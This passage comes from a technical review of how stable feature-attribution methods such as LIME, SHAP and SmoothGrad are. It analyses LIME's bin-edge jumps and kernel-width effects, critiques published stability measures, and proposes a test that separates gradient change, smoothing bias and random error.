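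If the model also varies, for instance because an analyst compares several trained networks, the total variance has two parts. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the total as the variance between the models' average explanations plus the average variance between runs on one model. They run LIME once on each sampled model, which measures the total but cannot separate the two parts. Several runs per model would make it possible to separate them.

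### How repeatable LIME is in practice

Recent measurements mostly concern the on-off version of LIME and compare rankings instead of scores. The closer together the scores are, the smaller the error that can change their ranking.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) explained 100 ImageNet photographs ten times each. Like Tan and colleagues, who used ten seeds per image, they kept the division into regions fixed so that only the perturbed samples varied. For the ten highest-scoring regions, the average Kendall's W was 0.889, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. Agreement fell to 0.852 and 0.723 when generative models filled in the hidden regions. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the filling for one region then depends on which others are hidden.

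How an image is divided into regions can matter even more. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.975 with a plain grid of 16 regions, 0.933 with boxes around the text, and 0.432 with Quickshift, a standard algorithm for photographs. When they varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000, images with more regions needed more samples before the rankings settled. Adding increasingly fine grids to the text boxes lowered the correlation from 0.843 to 0.615, which suggests that the number of regions matters as well as their fit to the page.

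On tabular data, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a median rank correlation between repeats of 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for SHAP. Its main analysis uses the same seed for binned and unbinned features and compares the differences between them with the variation between seeds. This is a cautious standard if sharing the seed cancels some of the random error.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets. They counted how many of the leading features had score distributions that barely overlapped, so that their order was reliable. With a random forest and equal sample settings, SHAP reliably ordered more features than LIME for every input in two datasets. On heart disease data the gap was smaller, and LIME did at least as well as SHAP for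 36 per cent of inputs.

*ITL-LIME* (2025) replaces LIME's random perturbations with real examples, and it selected the same features in every run. In one test on a neural network, the features selected in different runs had a Jaccard index of 0.79 for ordinary LIME and 0.97 for S-LIME. But a fixed set of examples can still give a poor estimate of the local slopes, and repeating the run would not reveal the error.

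## How the standard LIME software departs from the smooth theory

The stability limits for LIME derived so far hold for C-LIME, which fits a linear model to Gaussian samples around the input. The standard LIME package fits its linear model to binary features, and its samples spread over the whole dataset or, for images, are heavily altered versions of the input. Curvature therefore matters less than in the Gaussian theory, but the software adds other sources of instability.

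The documentation of the LIME package lists these defaults, where d is the number of columns:

| Setting | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| A feature counts as 1 if | The sample is in the same quartile bin as x | The sample shows that region of the image |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance from x | Euclidean | Cosine |
| Kernel width ν | 0.75√d | 0.25 |
| Linear fit | Ridge regression | Ridge regression |
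| Most features reported | 10 | 100,000, in effect all |

A sample at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/(2ν²)), so ν corresponds to w/√2 in the formula given earlier.

### A jump at every bin edge

For a table of continuous features, the package works as follows:

1. Split each feature at the quartiles of the training data, which gives four bins.
2. For each sample, pick one bin per feature at random. Then draw a value from a Gaussian cut off at the bin's edges, with the mean and standard deviation of the training data in that bin.
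3. Record a 1 for each feature whose bin is the same as x's, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Weight the sample by exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of zeros.
5. Regress the model's outputs on the zeros and ones.

Within a bin, the exact value of x has almost no effect on the scores. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the scores in closed form for unlimited samples and no ridge penalty, and shows that two inputs in the same bins then receive the same scores. In a real run, x itself is one of the 5,000 samples, so its exact value makes a very small difference.

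With p bins per feature and equal weights, the score of feature i is

p/(p − 1) × (average output with feature i in x's bin − average output overall)

With a single feature, the score is the average output in x's bin minus the average output in the other bins. Suppose the training data are spread evenly between 0 and 4, so the bin edges are at 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the scores for two functions.

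| Bin | Gradient of x² | LIME score for x² | Gradient of x | LIME score for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −6.67 | 1 | −2.00 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | −4.00 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 to 4 | 6 to 8 | 9.33 | 1 | 2.00 |

As the input moves from 1.99 to 2.01, the gradient of x² rises from 3.98 to 4.02, while the LIME score jumps from −4.00 to 1.33. The negative score is correct as a comparison of bins, because x² is lower between 1 and 2 than on average elsewhere. But anyone who reads it as a slope will wrongly conclude that raising x lowers the output, when x² increases throughout the range.

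The jump at an edge is p/(p − 1) times the difference between the average outputs in the two neighbouring bins. It occurs even for the linear function x, which has no curvature, and neither smoothing bias nor random error causes it. These jumps make the stability constant L infinite for almost any model. They can also be common, since about 19 per cent of inputs cross at least one edge when 20 independent Gaussian features each move by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that bin edges may explain some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed in LIME.

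They recommend more bins, or none, to users who care about the exact value of x. More bins make each jump smaller, but the scores do not approach the gradient. For one feature, the scores approach f(x) minus the average output. For a linear model, this is the slope times the distance of x from its mean, which is also the SHAP score. This fits the earlier finding that LIME's scores on life-expectancy data were close to SHAP's and not to the gradient.

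The number of bins can also reduce a feature's score to almost zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a ten-feature linear model, using data spread evenly between −10 and 10 and an input near the centre. The scores were clearly non-zero with four bins but all close to zero with five, because the average of the middle bin equals the average of the other four.

### What the kernel width does to binned scores

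At the default width, the kernel hardly makes the fit local. A typical sample falls outside x's bin in three quarters of the features and still has a weight of about 0.51, however many features there are.

With unlimited samples and no penalty, the kernel width does not affect LIME's attributions for a model that adds up separate functions of single features. Garreau and von Luxburg point this out for linear models, and their formula implies it for every additive model. For each feature, the kernel multiplies the weights of all samples outside x's bin by the same factor, so their average output stays the same. The wave function 2x₁ + 0.1 cos(20x₂) is additive, so narrowing the kernel to capture its local slope will produce no change beyond random error.

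When features interact, the width can shrink a score, cancel it or reverse its sign. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(x₂ − 0.1)

with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At (0.75, 0.25), the slope along x₁ is 0.15. Let u = exp(−1/(2ν²)), the factor by which each zero lowers a sample's weight. The LIME score of x₁ is then

(0.15 − 0.55u) / (1 + 3u)

This value approaches 0.15 at very small widths and reaches zero at ν = 0.62. At the default width for two features, 1.06, it is −0.07. The narrow kernel mostly compares samples whose x₂ is in the input's bin, where x₂ is above 0.1. The wide kernel includes many samples with x₂ below 0.1, where raising x₁ lowers the output. Garreau and von Luxburg observed such a reversal for a kernel regressor that they trained on wine data. They consider the default width satisfactory because it is far from the very small widths at which all scores vanish.

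Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found that some kernel widths make a feature's score zero even when the model is linear. That analysis measures distance in the original input space, so samples outside x's bin no longer have equal weights. A feature's score is then its slope times the difference between its weighted averages inside and outside the bin. For f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight unused features, a width of 1 gave scores of 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes have the same size. At a width of 0.53, the second score was zero.

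The cancellation occurs when the weighted centre of all the samples falls at the middle of the bin. With standard Gaussian data and quartile bins, a feature with a value of 0.432 scores zero at a kernel width of 0.53, whatever its slope. At smaller kernel widths the score has the opposite sign to the slope, because the samples just outside the bin are mostly above it.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested how much the width matters on the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80 per cent of the data and explained its predictions for the rest at two widths, the median distance between applicants and half that distance. Twenty per cent of the scores changed sign. They don't report a repeated run at an unchanged width, so random error may account for some of these reversals, especially among scores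 near zero.

They also tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses locally. Their function is X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is at most zero and X₃ + X₄ otherwise. Over 50 runs, when X₆ was excluded, 53 per cent of the two features LIME ranked highest were ones the model used at that input. A global method that gives every input the same scores reached 50 per cent. LIME did little better because it mixes the two halves of the model almost equally. According to the closed form, samples on the input's own side of the switch carry only 52 per cent of the total weight at the default width for six features.

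### Running LIME without bins

Users can turn the bins off with a single setting. The package then draws Gaussian samples with the standard deviations of the training data, but it centres them on the mean of the data instead of on x. The kernel shifts the effective centre towards x, but only slightly when there are many features. If distances are in standard deviations, the effective centre with d features lies a fraction 1/(1 + 0.5625d) of the way from the mean to x, which is 15 per cent for ten features.

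By Stein's lemma, the scores are then the gradient of the smoothed function at that point, not at x. When the input moves, that point moves only 15 per cent as far, so the attribution is very stable, but mainly because it hardly depends on the input.

A second setting, `sample_around_instance`, centres the samples on x. With this setting and no bins, the Gaussian theory applies, apart from the ridge penalty and feature selection. The effective sampling scale is still large, at 0.92 standard deviations for ten features. In the LIME repository, the developers list better alternatives to bins and better ways to sample around a point among their planned improvements.

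### Images with hidden regions

The package divides an image into regions of similar colour, called superpixels, and hides each one with probability one half. With unlimited samples and equal weights, a region's score is the average output when the region is visible minus the average output when it is hidden. The repository's introduction to LIME gives the same interpretation of word scores, with the example that deleting two words with scores of 0.14 and 0.12 should lower a probability of 0.57 to about 0.31.

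LIME makes large changes to the input. Tan and colleagues found that its samples of ImageNet photographs are about 0.7‖x‖ from the original x, where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values. This distance is expected if black replaces the hidden regions, since hiding half of them removes half of ‖x‖² on average, and √½ is about 0.71.

If the regions and replacement colours stay fixed, the earlier limit for methods that remove features applies, so moving the image by a distance D changes each score by at most 2G·D, whatever the curvature. But a small change in the pixels can move the regions' borders, much as a small change to a tabular input can move it into another bin. By default, the package also uses a new random seed to divide the image into regions on every call.

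As the kernel narrows, LIME's scores for an image approach those of leave-one-out rather than the gradient. A narrower kernel gives more weight to samples with few hidden regions, but hiding even one region changes its pixels completely.

Tan and colleagues traced much of LIME's random error to narrow kernels. In their formula, each hidden region multiplies a sample's weight by exp(−1/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. With 20 regions and σ = 0.25, a typical sample hides ten regions and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A sample that hides one region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only two samples in 100,000 hide fewer than two regions. The ridge penalty then dominates the fit and pushes the scores towards zero. In one example, two runs, each with 16,384 samples, gave explanations with a Jaccard index below 0.4.

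Their remedy is to build the weights into the sampling distribution, as described earlier for Gaussian samples. Each region then stays visible with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

independently of the others, and every sample counts equally. At σ = 0.5, this probability is 0.982, so about 30 per cent of samples hide at least one of the 20 regions and provide useful information. With ordinary weighting at the same width, a typical sample would have a weight of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. At σ = 0.25, however, the remedy is of little practical use, because 1,000 samples would almost never hide a single region. Tan and colleagues also propose sampling from a distribution centred on the image, such as a Gaussian, which removes the dependence on a replacement colour.

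The diagnosis does not apply to the package's default kernel width for images, although it is also 0.25. Cosine distance depends on the share of hidden regions and never exceeds 1. A sample with half its regions hidden is at a distance of 0.29 and has a weight of 0.50, so the default image kernel is in effect about as wide as the default kernel for tabular data.

### The penalty and the choice of features

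At the default settings for tabular data, the ridge penalty has almost no effect. With ten features and 5,000 samples, it shrinks the scores by about 0.2 per cent, and Garreau and von Luxburg could not distinguish the results from ordinary least squares. The penalty matters when the weights are small. At ν = 0.5, it would shrink the same ten scores to a few per cent of their unpenalised size. The changes in scores between inputs would shrink too, as in the Gaussian case.

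Feature selection, by contrast, can turn a gradual change into a jump. When the user asks for at most six features, the package adds them one at a time. For more than six, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights.

Suppose C-LIME reported only the leading feature of 10x₁x₂. Halfway between P = (0.10, 0.02) and Q = (0.02, 0.10), both slopes are 0.6. The reported scores would jump from (0, 0.6) just on P's side of this midpoint to (0.6, 0) just on Q's side, a distance of 0.85, even though the function's gradient changes gradually.

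### Choosing the width by the quality of the fit

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) chooses the kernel width automatically. The user sets a target for R², the share of the variation in the sampled outputs that the linear model reproduces, such as 0.9, and the method searches for the largest width that reaches it. Visani and colleagues expected wider kernels to worsen the fit but make the scores more repeatable, and they found both trends on a function of one feature. They also recommend dropping the ridge penalty, because the model's outputs contain no noise for it to suppress.

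In OptiLIME, "stability" means agreement between repeated runs on the same input. R² does not measure how the scores change when the input moves. For C-LIME on the wave function with σ = 0.01, the linear fit is excellent within the small neighbourhoods of both A = (1, 0.05) and B = (1, −0.05), with an R² of 0.997 at each. But the second score is −1.65 at A and 1.65 at B, because the model's slope reverses between them.

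R² also does not always fall as the neighbourhood widens. On the same function it drops to 0.89 near σ = 0.08 and then rises again, because the term 2x₁ accounts for a growing share of the variation. R² is 0.90 at both σ = 0.063 and σ = 0.098, but the second score at A is −0.76 at the first width and −0.24 at the second. At σ = 0.2, R² is 0.97 even though the second score is close to zero. A single strong linear feature can therefore produce a high R² while the fit misses the other features entirely.

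Because OptiLIME picks a separate width for each input, two attributions may describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. Visani and colleagues applied OptiLIME to a model of mortality risk trained on medical records of 14,407 people. One more year of age added 3.56 points of risk for a person aged 65, but 0.79 for one aged 49. OptiLIME had chosen a somewhat larger width for the older person. The model may well treat age differently at 49 and at 65, but measuring the difference would require a comparison at equal widths.

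### Surrogates that can bend

If no linear model fits a curved function well, LIME could fit a nonlinear model instead. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) presents HF-LIME, which draws samples directly from a ball around the input and fits a spline made of hinge functions. A hinge function is zero on one side of a point called a knot and rises in a straight line on the other.

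The experiments compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling but a linear fit. They covered five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths. The measure was the root mean squared error between the surrogate's outputs and the model's.

| Comparison | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|
| LEMON against LIME | 47.0% |
| HF-LIME against LIME | 64.8% |
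| HF-LIME against LEMON | 32.0% |

Most of the improvement over LIME thus came from sampling closer to the input, even with a linear fit. The spline helped most with random forests. For a forest trained on diabetes data, at a width of 0.1, the error was 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. For a neural network on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, LEMON had the lowest error at 0.228, compared with 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.985 for LIME. Since the outputs are probabilities, a surrogate that always returned 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. LIME had probably fitted its linear model mostly to inputs outside the region where the team tested it.

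Shrestha and colleagues describe HF-LIME as more stable because its error varies less from input to input, but they did not test how much its scores change when the input moves. When a surrogate follows the model's curvature more closely, its slope also changes more with the input, and the slope of a spline made of hinges jumps at every knot.

A curved surrogate is also hard to reduce to one score per feature. HF-LIME takes the coefficient of each hinge as its contribution and combines the contributions for each feature. If it simply adds them, even a linear function can score zero. For example, with a knot at t, the function x equals t plus a rising hinge with coefficient 1 and a falling hinge with coefficient −1, and the two coefficients cancel. Reporting the whole curve would avoid this problem, but would no longer attribute a single number to each feature.

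## Measuring instability without confusing its causes

When an analyst runs a sampling-based method at two inputs, the difference between the two sets of scores is a sum of three terms:

difference = change in the gradient + change in the smoothing bias + random error

Most published stability measures capture only the total change in the attributions, sometimes divided by another quantity. A high value can come from a curved model or too few samples, and a low value can come from a nearly linear model or heavy smoothing.

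### Change per unit of distance

The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is the local version of the stability constant L. It is the largest value of ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all inputs x′ within a chosen radius r of x. The maximum sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues is the largest value of the numerator alone, so it is at most r times the Lipschitz estimate. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) lists both among the robustness measures in use.

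The Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity both require a search for the neighbour that gives the largest value. If the attributions are exact, an incomplete search can only underestimate the maximum. If they contain random error, the search also favours neighbours with large errors, so it can overestimate the maximum. For example, SmoothGrad can be run on the wave function 2x₁ + 0.1 cos(20x₂) at A = (1, 0.05), with σ = 0.1 and 50 fresh samples per run. Comparing A with 40 neighbours at a distance of 0.01 then gives a Lipschitz estimate of about 60. With unlimited samples the ratio could not exceed 5.4, and even for the plain gradient it never exceeds 40. Maximum sensitivity is about 0.6, but with unlimited samples it would be about 0.03.

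Something similar probably happened in 2023. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues) tested SmoothGrad with only 10 samples on a ResNet50 image classifier, comparing each of 50 photographs with 50 slightly altered copies. The average Lipschitz estimate was 2.99 for SmoothGrad and 0.64 for the plain gradient, even though smoothing a network usually makes the attribution change less.

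To introduce their measure, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to a linear support vector machine and a two-layer neural network, using synthetic data with two features. Both methods gave stable scores for the linear classifier. For the network, the scores varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs, and the two methods often disagreed. The methods were the same for both models, so the model clearly matters. But random error also tends to grow with curvature, so replacing the linear classifier with a network can increase both this error and the changes in score that would occur without it.

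They then estimated the Lipschitz constant on standard datasets, with random forests as the models, and on images of handwritten digits. An optimiser searched for the worst neighbour using 200 runs of each explanation method, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They concluded that perturbation-based methods are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. They reported no repeated runs at a fixed input, so it is unclear how much of LIME's instability was random error. Random error raises the estimate, but using only 40 runs tends to lower it, because a shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum.

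In the robustness experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, described earlier, the sampling scale of 1 was much larger than the distance between neighbouring inputs, which was typically 0.14 for two features and 0.39 for fifteen. Smoothing at that scale removes more than 99 per cent of the amplitude of any wave shorter than two units. On the wave function, both SmoothGrad and C-LIME would converge to (2, 0) at every input, as they would for the linear function 2x₁. Both methods would therefore appear almost perfectly stable in this experiment, even though the function's gradient reverses within a distance of 0.1.

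The experiment shows how quickly random error disappears as the number of samples grows. SmoothGrad's attributions differed less between neighbouring inputs than C-LIME's, and since the two methods have the same limit, random error must account for the difference. But no plot shows how much the plain gradient changed between the same inputs, so readers cannot tell whether the networks were nearly linear or whether smoothing had removed their curvature.

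### Change relative to the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz estimate assumes that the model behaves in the same way at both inputs. They divide by a change in the model's behaviour instead. Their relative output stability is the largest value of

‖(a(x) − a(x′)) / a(x)‖ / max( |f(x) − f(x′)|, ε_min )

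over neighbours with the same predicted class. The division by a(x) is done feature by feature, and ε_min is a small number that prevents division by zero. Two variants divide by the relative change in the input or in the activations of a hidden layer. Higher values mean less stability.

One study compared seven explanation methods on credit, bail and income data, using 100 inputs per dataset and 50 altered copies of each input. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the output and hidden-layer variants of the stability measure, ahead of the other methods by 12.7 per cent on average.

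The output variant fails when two inputs have the same output but different gradients, as at A and B = (1, −0.05), where the wave function's slope in the second feature reverses sign. The denominator falls to ε_min and the gradient's score is 2/ε_min, which becomes arbitrarily bad as ε_min is made smaller. SmoothGrad gets the same score at every σ because smoothing shrinks the second feature's attribution by the same factor at both inputs.

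The input variant depends on where a feature's zero lies. Moving x₂ from 0.05 to −0.05 is a relative change of 200 per cent, so the ratio for the gradient is 1. If 10 were added to every value of the feature, the same step would be a change of about 1 per cent and the ratio would be 201.

Xu-Darme and colleagues propose local surrogate stability. Each attribution defines a linear approximation of the model,

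E_x(z) = f(x) + a(x)·(z − x)

and the measure compares the approximations from x and x′ at the midpoint m between them. It is the largest value of

|E_x(m) − E_x′(m)| / ‖x − x′‖

over the neighbours of x. They wanted to stop constant attributions from winning. In their tests, two artificial maps that do not depend on the photograph had perfect Lipschitz estimates of zero, but scored 3.70 and 0.61 on the new measure, compared with 0.00 for the gradient.

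However, substituting the formula for E turns the numerator into

| ½(a(x) + a(x′))·(x′ − x) − (f(x′) − f(x)) |

which contains the average of the two attributions, not the difference between them. As the neighbours approach x, the measure tends to ‖a(x) − ∇f(x)‖ for any attribution that varies continuously. It is then a measure of faithfulness at the point. For the gradient of any quadratic it is exactly zero, even for 10x₁x₂, whose gradient has a stability constant of 10. This fits the team's own results: across seven methods, local surrogate stability gave the same ranking as a measure of how well the scores predict nearby outputs.

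The table compares the measures at A with a radius of 0.1. SmoothGrad has σ = 0.1 and unlimited samples.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Constant scores (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 35.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 3.37 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Relative output stability | 2/ε_min | 2/ε_min | Undefined (0/0) |
| Local surrogate stability | 0.55 | 1.68 | 1.92 |

The constant scores are the most stable by the first two measures and the least stable by the last.

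Two stability measures also disagree in *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025), which compared seven explanation methods for vision transformers on photographs of Mexican buildings. The Lipschitz estimates ranged from 1.76 to 13.5, but six of the seven methods had a local surrogate stability between 0.0019 and 0.0021. This may be because attention maps are not slopes. If their values are small compared with the model's slopes, the change in the model's output dominates the numerator of the local surrogate measure, and that change is the same for every method.

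### Overlap between the highest scores

For images, researchers often compare only the highest-scoring pixels. If S and T are the sets of the k highest-scoring pixels in the two maps, the top-k overlap is

|S ∩ T| / k

*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) found that this measure penalises small local shifts too heavily. A high score that moves by one pixel counts as a complete loss, even if it stays on the same part of the object. Random noise can therefore appear as damaging under this measure as a deliberate search for a misleading attribution.

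Their alternative counts a pixel as preserved if it lies within a few pixels of a top pixel in the other map. They tested it on Integrated Gradients, using an attack designed to change the top pixels. On small images of digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), the plain overlap was near 40 per cent, but allowing a shift of one pixel raised it above 90 per cent, so much of the apparent instability came from small shifts in position.

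But part of the increase comes from the more lenient count. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the team used k = 100. Two unrelated sets of 100 scattered pixels would overlap by about 13 per cent on the plain measure and by about 70 per cent with a one-pixel allowance. The top pixels in real maps are more clustered, so their chance overlap differs, but a score above 90 per cent is still less impressive than it looks. The allowance inflates the score less on larger images where the top pixels make up a smaller share.

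Overlap also leaves out the size and sign of the scores. Feature 1 has the highest score at both A and B, so the top-1 overlap is perfect even though the slope of feature 2 reverses. Conversely, a tiny change can reduce the overlap to zero if it swaps the ranks of two nearly equal scores. Allowing for local shifts does not help with tabular data, because the columns usually have no meaningful neighbours.

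### A reliability index and its bound

Sengupta and colleagues introduced the Explanation Reliability Index in February 2026. It has components for several kinds of change, including retraining and redundant features. The component for small input changes is

1 / (1 + average distance between a(x) and a(x + δ))

where δ is random noise. A value of 1 means that the attribution does not change. The average describes typical noise better than a worst case does, but the index depends on the units of the output. For the gradient at A and noise of standard deviation 0.01, it is 0.85. Dividing the model's output by 100 raises it to 0.998, although the relative scores change as much as before.

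Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets a perfect 1 on the index, so they recommend combining the index with a test of usefulness. They present their own method, MCIR, as a counterexample that depends on the input and is still reliable. But they also report that its average change is exactly zero by construction. Under Gaussian noise, this is possible only if MCIR gives practically every input the same scores, so by this test it is constant too.

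Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the index. It assumes that the model's output changes by at most L_f times the change in the input, and the explanation by at most L_E times the change in its own argument. For input changes no longer than ε, the index is then at least

1 / (1 + L_E L_f ε)

The proof takes that argument to be the model's output, writing the explanation as E(f(x)), so two inputs with the same output would have to receive the same attribution. The gradients at A and B violate this, as do those at P and Q on 10x₁x₂, so no finite L_E exists for either function. The assumption holds for logistic regression, where the output determines the weighted sum of the features and therefore the gradient.

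No bound based on L_f alone could replace the theorem, because bounding the size of the gradient does not bound how fast it changes, as the earlier example of (G/k) sin(kx) showed.

An appendix to the paper contains a correct version, in which the explanation depends directly on the input. The explanation's average change is then at most its local Lipschitz constant times the average length of δ. For the gradient, this constant is at most the curvature bound β. For SmoothGrad and C-LIME with unlimited samples, one can use the earlier limit β·P(|Z| ≤ G/(βσ)).

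### A test that separates the causes

Four measurements are enough to separate the three terms for a given pair of inputs. In the wave function example, the first score is 2 at both A and the nearby input C = (1, 0.04), so only the second score matters.

Suppose an analyst runs SmoothGrad once at each input with σ = 0.1 and 50 samples. The two scores typically differ by about 0.22, which suggests a ratio of 22 per unit of distance. The gradient's own ratio is 25, so the analyst might conclude that the attribution is following the model. The agreement is a coincidence, as the test reveals:

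1. **Repeat the run at one input.** At A, the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.20. Two separate runs therefore differ by about 0.28 (one standard deviation) from random error alone, which is enough to explain the observed 0.22. Twenty repeats estimate this variation to within about 16 per cent.
2. **Compare the inputs with shared noise.** With the same 5,000 noise vectors at A and C, the change is 0.034, with a standard error of 0.004. The smoothed attribution does change, but by only 3.4 per unit of distance.
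3. **Compute the change in the true gradient.** The slope moves from −1.68 to −1.43, a change of 0.248. The change in the smoothing bias is the difference between 0.034 and 0.248, or −0.214, so smoothing has removed 86 per cent of the model's change.
4. **Repeat the comparison at several values of σ.** The table gives the results.

| σ | Change from A to C | Bias at A | Random error, separate runs of 50 | Random error, 5,000 shared samples |
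|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.243 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| 0.02 | 0.229 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.0017 |
| 0.05 | 0.151 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 1.46 | 0.28 | 0.0040 |
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 1.68 | 0.28 | 0.0040 |

The second column gives the change with unlimited samples, and the last two give standard deviations. At σ = 0.01, the scores follow the gradient closely and two separate runs are enough to detect the change. At σ = 0.2, the smoothed attribution is almost perfectly stable, but results from separate runs of 50 samples would vary the most.

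The sweep also indicates the kind of curvature, since the change shrinks as σ increases on a wave but not on a quadratic or an exponential.

Step 3 should compare the scores themselves as well as their changes. On x³, for example, the bias is the same at every input, so comparing only the changes would miss it.

If the model returns only outputs, central differences can replace the exact gradient. For each feature, the analyst computes (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/(2h), where h is a small step in that feature. For the wave function and h = 0.001, the error at A is about 0.0001. Decision trees and forests have no useful gradient, so the comparison has to use changes in output over a stated step. With the standard LIME software, bin edges may also cause instability, because the attribution can jump when an input crosses one. A sign of such a jump is that the ratio of attribution change to input distance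 keeps growing as the two inputs approach each other, even with shared noise.

The test can also replace the usual search for the worst neighbour. The analyst uses one set of noise vectors throughout the search, then recomputes the ratio for the selected pair with new ones. Without this recomputation, the result may reflect a neighbour at which the particular samples happened to differ.

Whether the 86 per cent reduction from smoothing is an improvement depends on what the explanation is for. Ye and Farnia distinguish debugging a model from understanding the phenomenon behind the data, as do Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who add that the second purpose may require an explanation more stable than the model itself.

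## Lowering the model's curvature, or reporting it with the attribution

Retraining the model can change the gradient that a faithful attribution has to follow, while smoothing the attribution leaves that gradient unchanged. If the retrained model's gradient hardly changes between nearby inputs, the exact gradient is a stable attribution without smoothing.

On the rippled bowl, x²/2 + 0.01 sin(100x), SmoothGrad with σ = 0.03 lowers the stability constant L from 101 to 2.1, but its result differs from the model's gradient by up to 0.99. If retraining produced the plain bowl, x²/2, the outputs would change by at most 0.01, L would fall to 1 without smoothing, and the gradient would describe the new model exactly.

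The plain bowl is a different function, however, so its attributions do not explain the rippled one. At x = 0, the plain bowl has a slope of 0 and the rippled bowl has a slope of 1. Retraining does not help explain a decision that the old model has already made. SmoothGrad would be perfectly faithful if the smoothed function f_σ also made the predictions, but each prediction would then take many runs of f.

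### Softer units

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing attributions after replacing every ReLU with softplus, log(1 + exp(kx))/k. The sharpness is called k here because β also stands for the curvature bound. The second derivative of softplus peaks at k/4, so a single unit with weights w has curvature at most k‖w‖²/4.

For a single unit, this replacement is a form of noise averaging:

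1. The slope of ReLU is 0 below zero and 1 above it.
2. Adding noise to the unit's input and averaging turns this slope into the probability that the noisy input is positive.
3. If the noise is logistic (a bell-shaped distribution close to the Gaussian) with scale 1/k, that probability is 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), which is the slope of softplus.

Averaging a ReLU's slope over Gaussian input noise with standard deviation 1.7/k gives the slope of a softplus with sharpness k to within 0.01. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each feature adds noise with standard deviation σ‖w‖ to the input of a unit with weights w, so replacing that unit's ReLU with softplus has much the same effect as SmoothGrad with σ = 1.7/(k‖w‖). Dombrowski and colleagues state that the two are exactly equal when the noise in each feature is independent and logistic. Their proof treats a weighted sum of logistic variables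 as logistic, which is true only if w has a single non-zero entry, so in general the equality is a close approximation.

For deeper networks, they found that softplus and SmoothGrad produce similar-looking maps. The softplus maps were about as hard to manipulate and needed only one pass through the network, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. Accuracy did not change, because the original ReLU network still made the predictions. But the map is the gradient of the softplus network, so it can differ from the ReLU network's gradient, as a SmoothGrad map can.

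*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* removed this mismatch in 2020 by training the network with softplus from the start, and added weight decay, which penalises large weights. The paper's upper bound on the Hessian is k/4 times a sum of products of the layers' weight norms. For three layers with a norm of 2 each, the sum is 2⁴ + 2⁵ + 2⁶ = 112. Cutting each norm by 10 per cent lowers the sum by 43 per cent, to 63, while the upper bound on the slope falls by 27 per cent.

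A third measure penalised the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian H at the training inputs. Computing H in full would take one backward pass per pixel, so the team drew a random vector v with standard Gaussian entries and used ‖Hv‖², whose average equals that sum. Since Hv is the gradient of v·∇f, each draw takes two backward passes.

They tested the three measures on CIFAR-10 by adding noise of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of the pixel range and correlating the maps before and after. The correlation was significantly higher for the networks trained with these measures, and highest with all three combined. The networks reached test accuracies of up to 88 per cent.

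### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, also from 2020, penalised only the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian. A ReLU network's class scores have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere, so the team used the Hessian of the training loss:

J (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Jᵀ

The columns of J are the gradients of the class scores before softmax, and p is the vector of class probabilities. The largest eigenvalue can be found from a matrix with one row and column per class, which for CIFAR-10 is 10 by 10 instead of 3,072 by 3,072.

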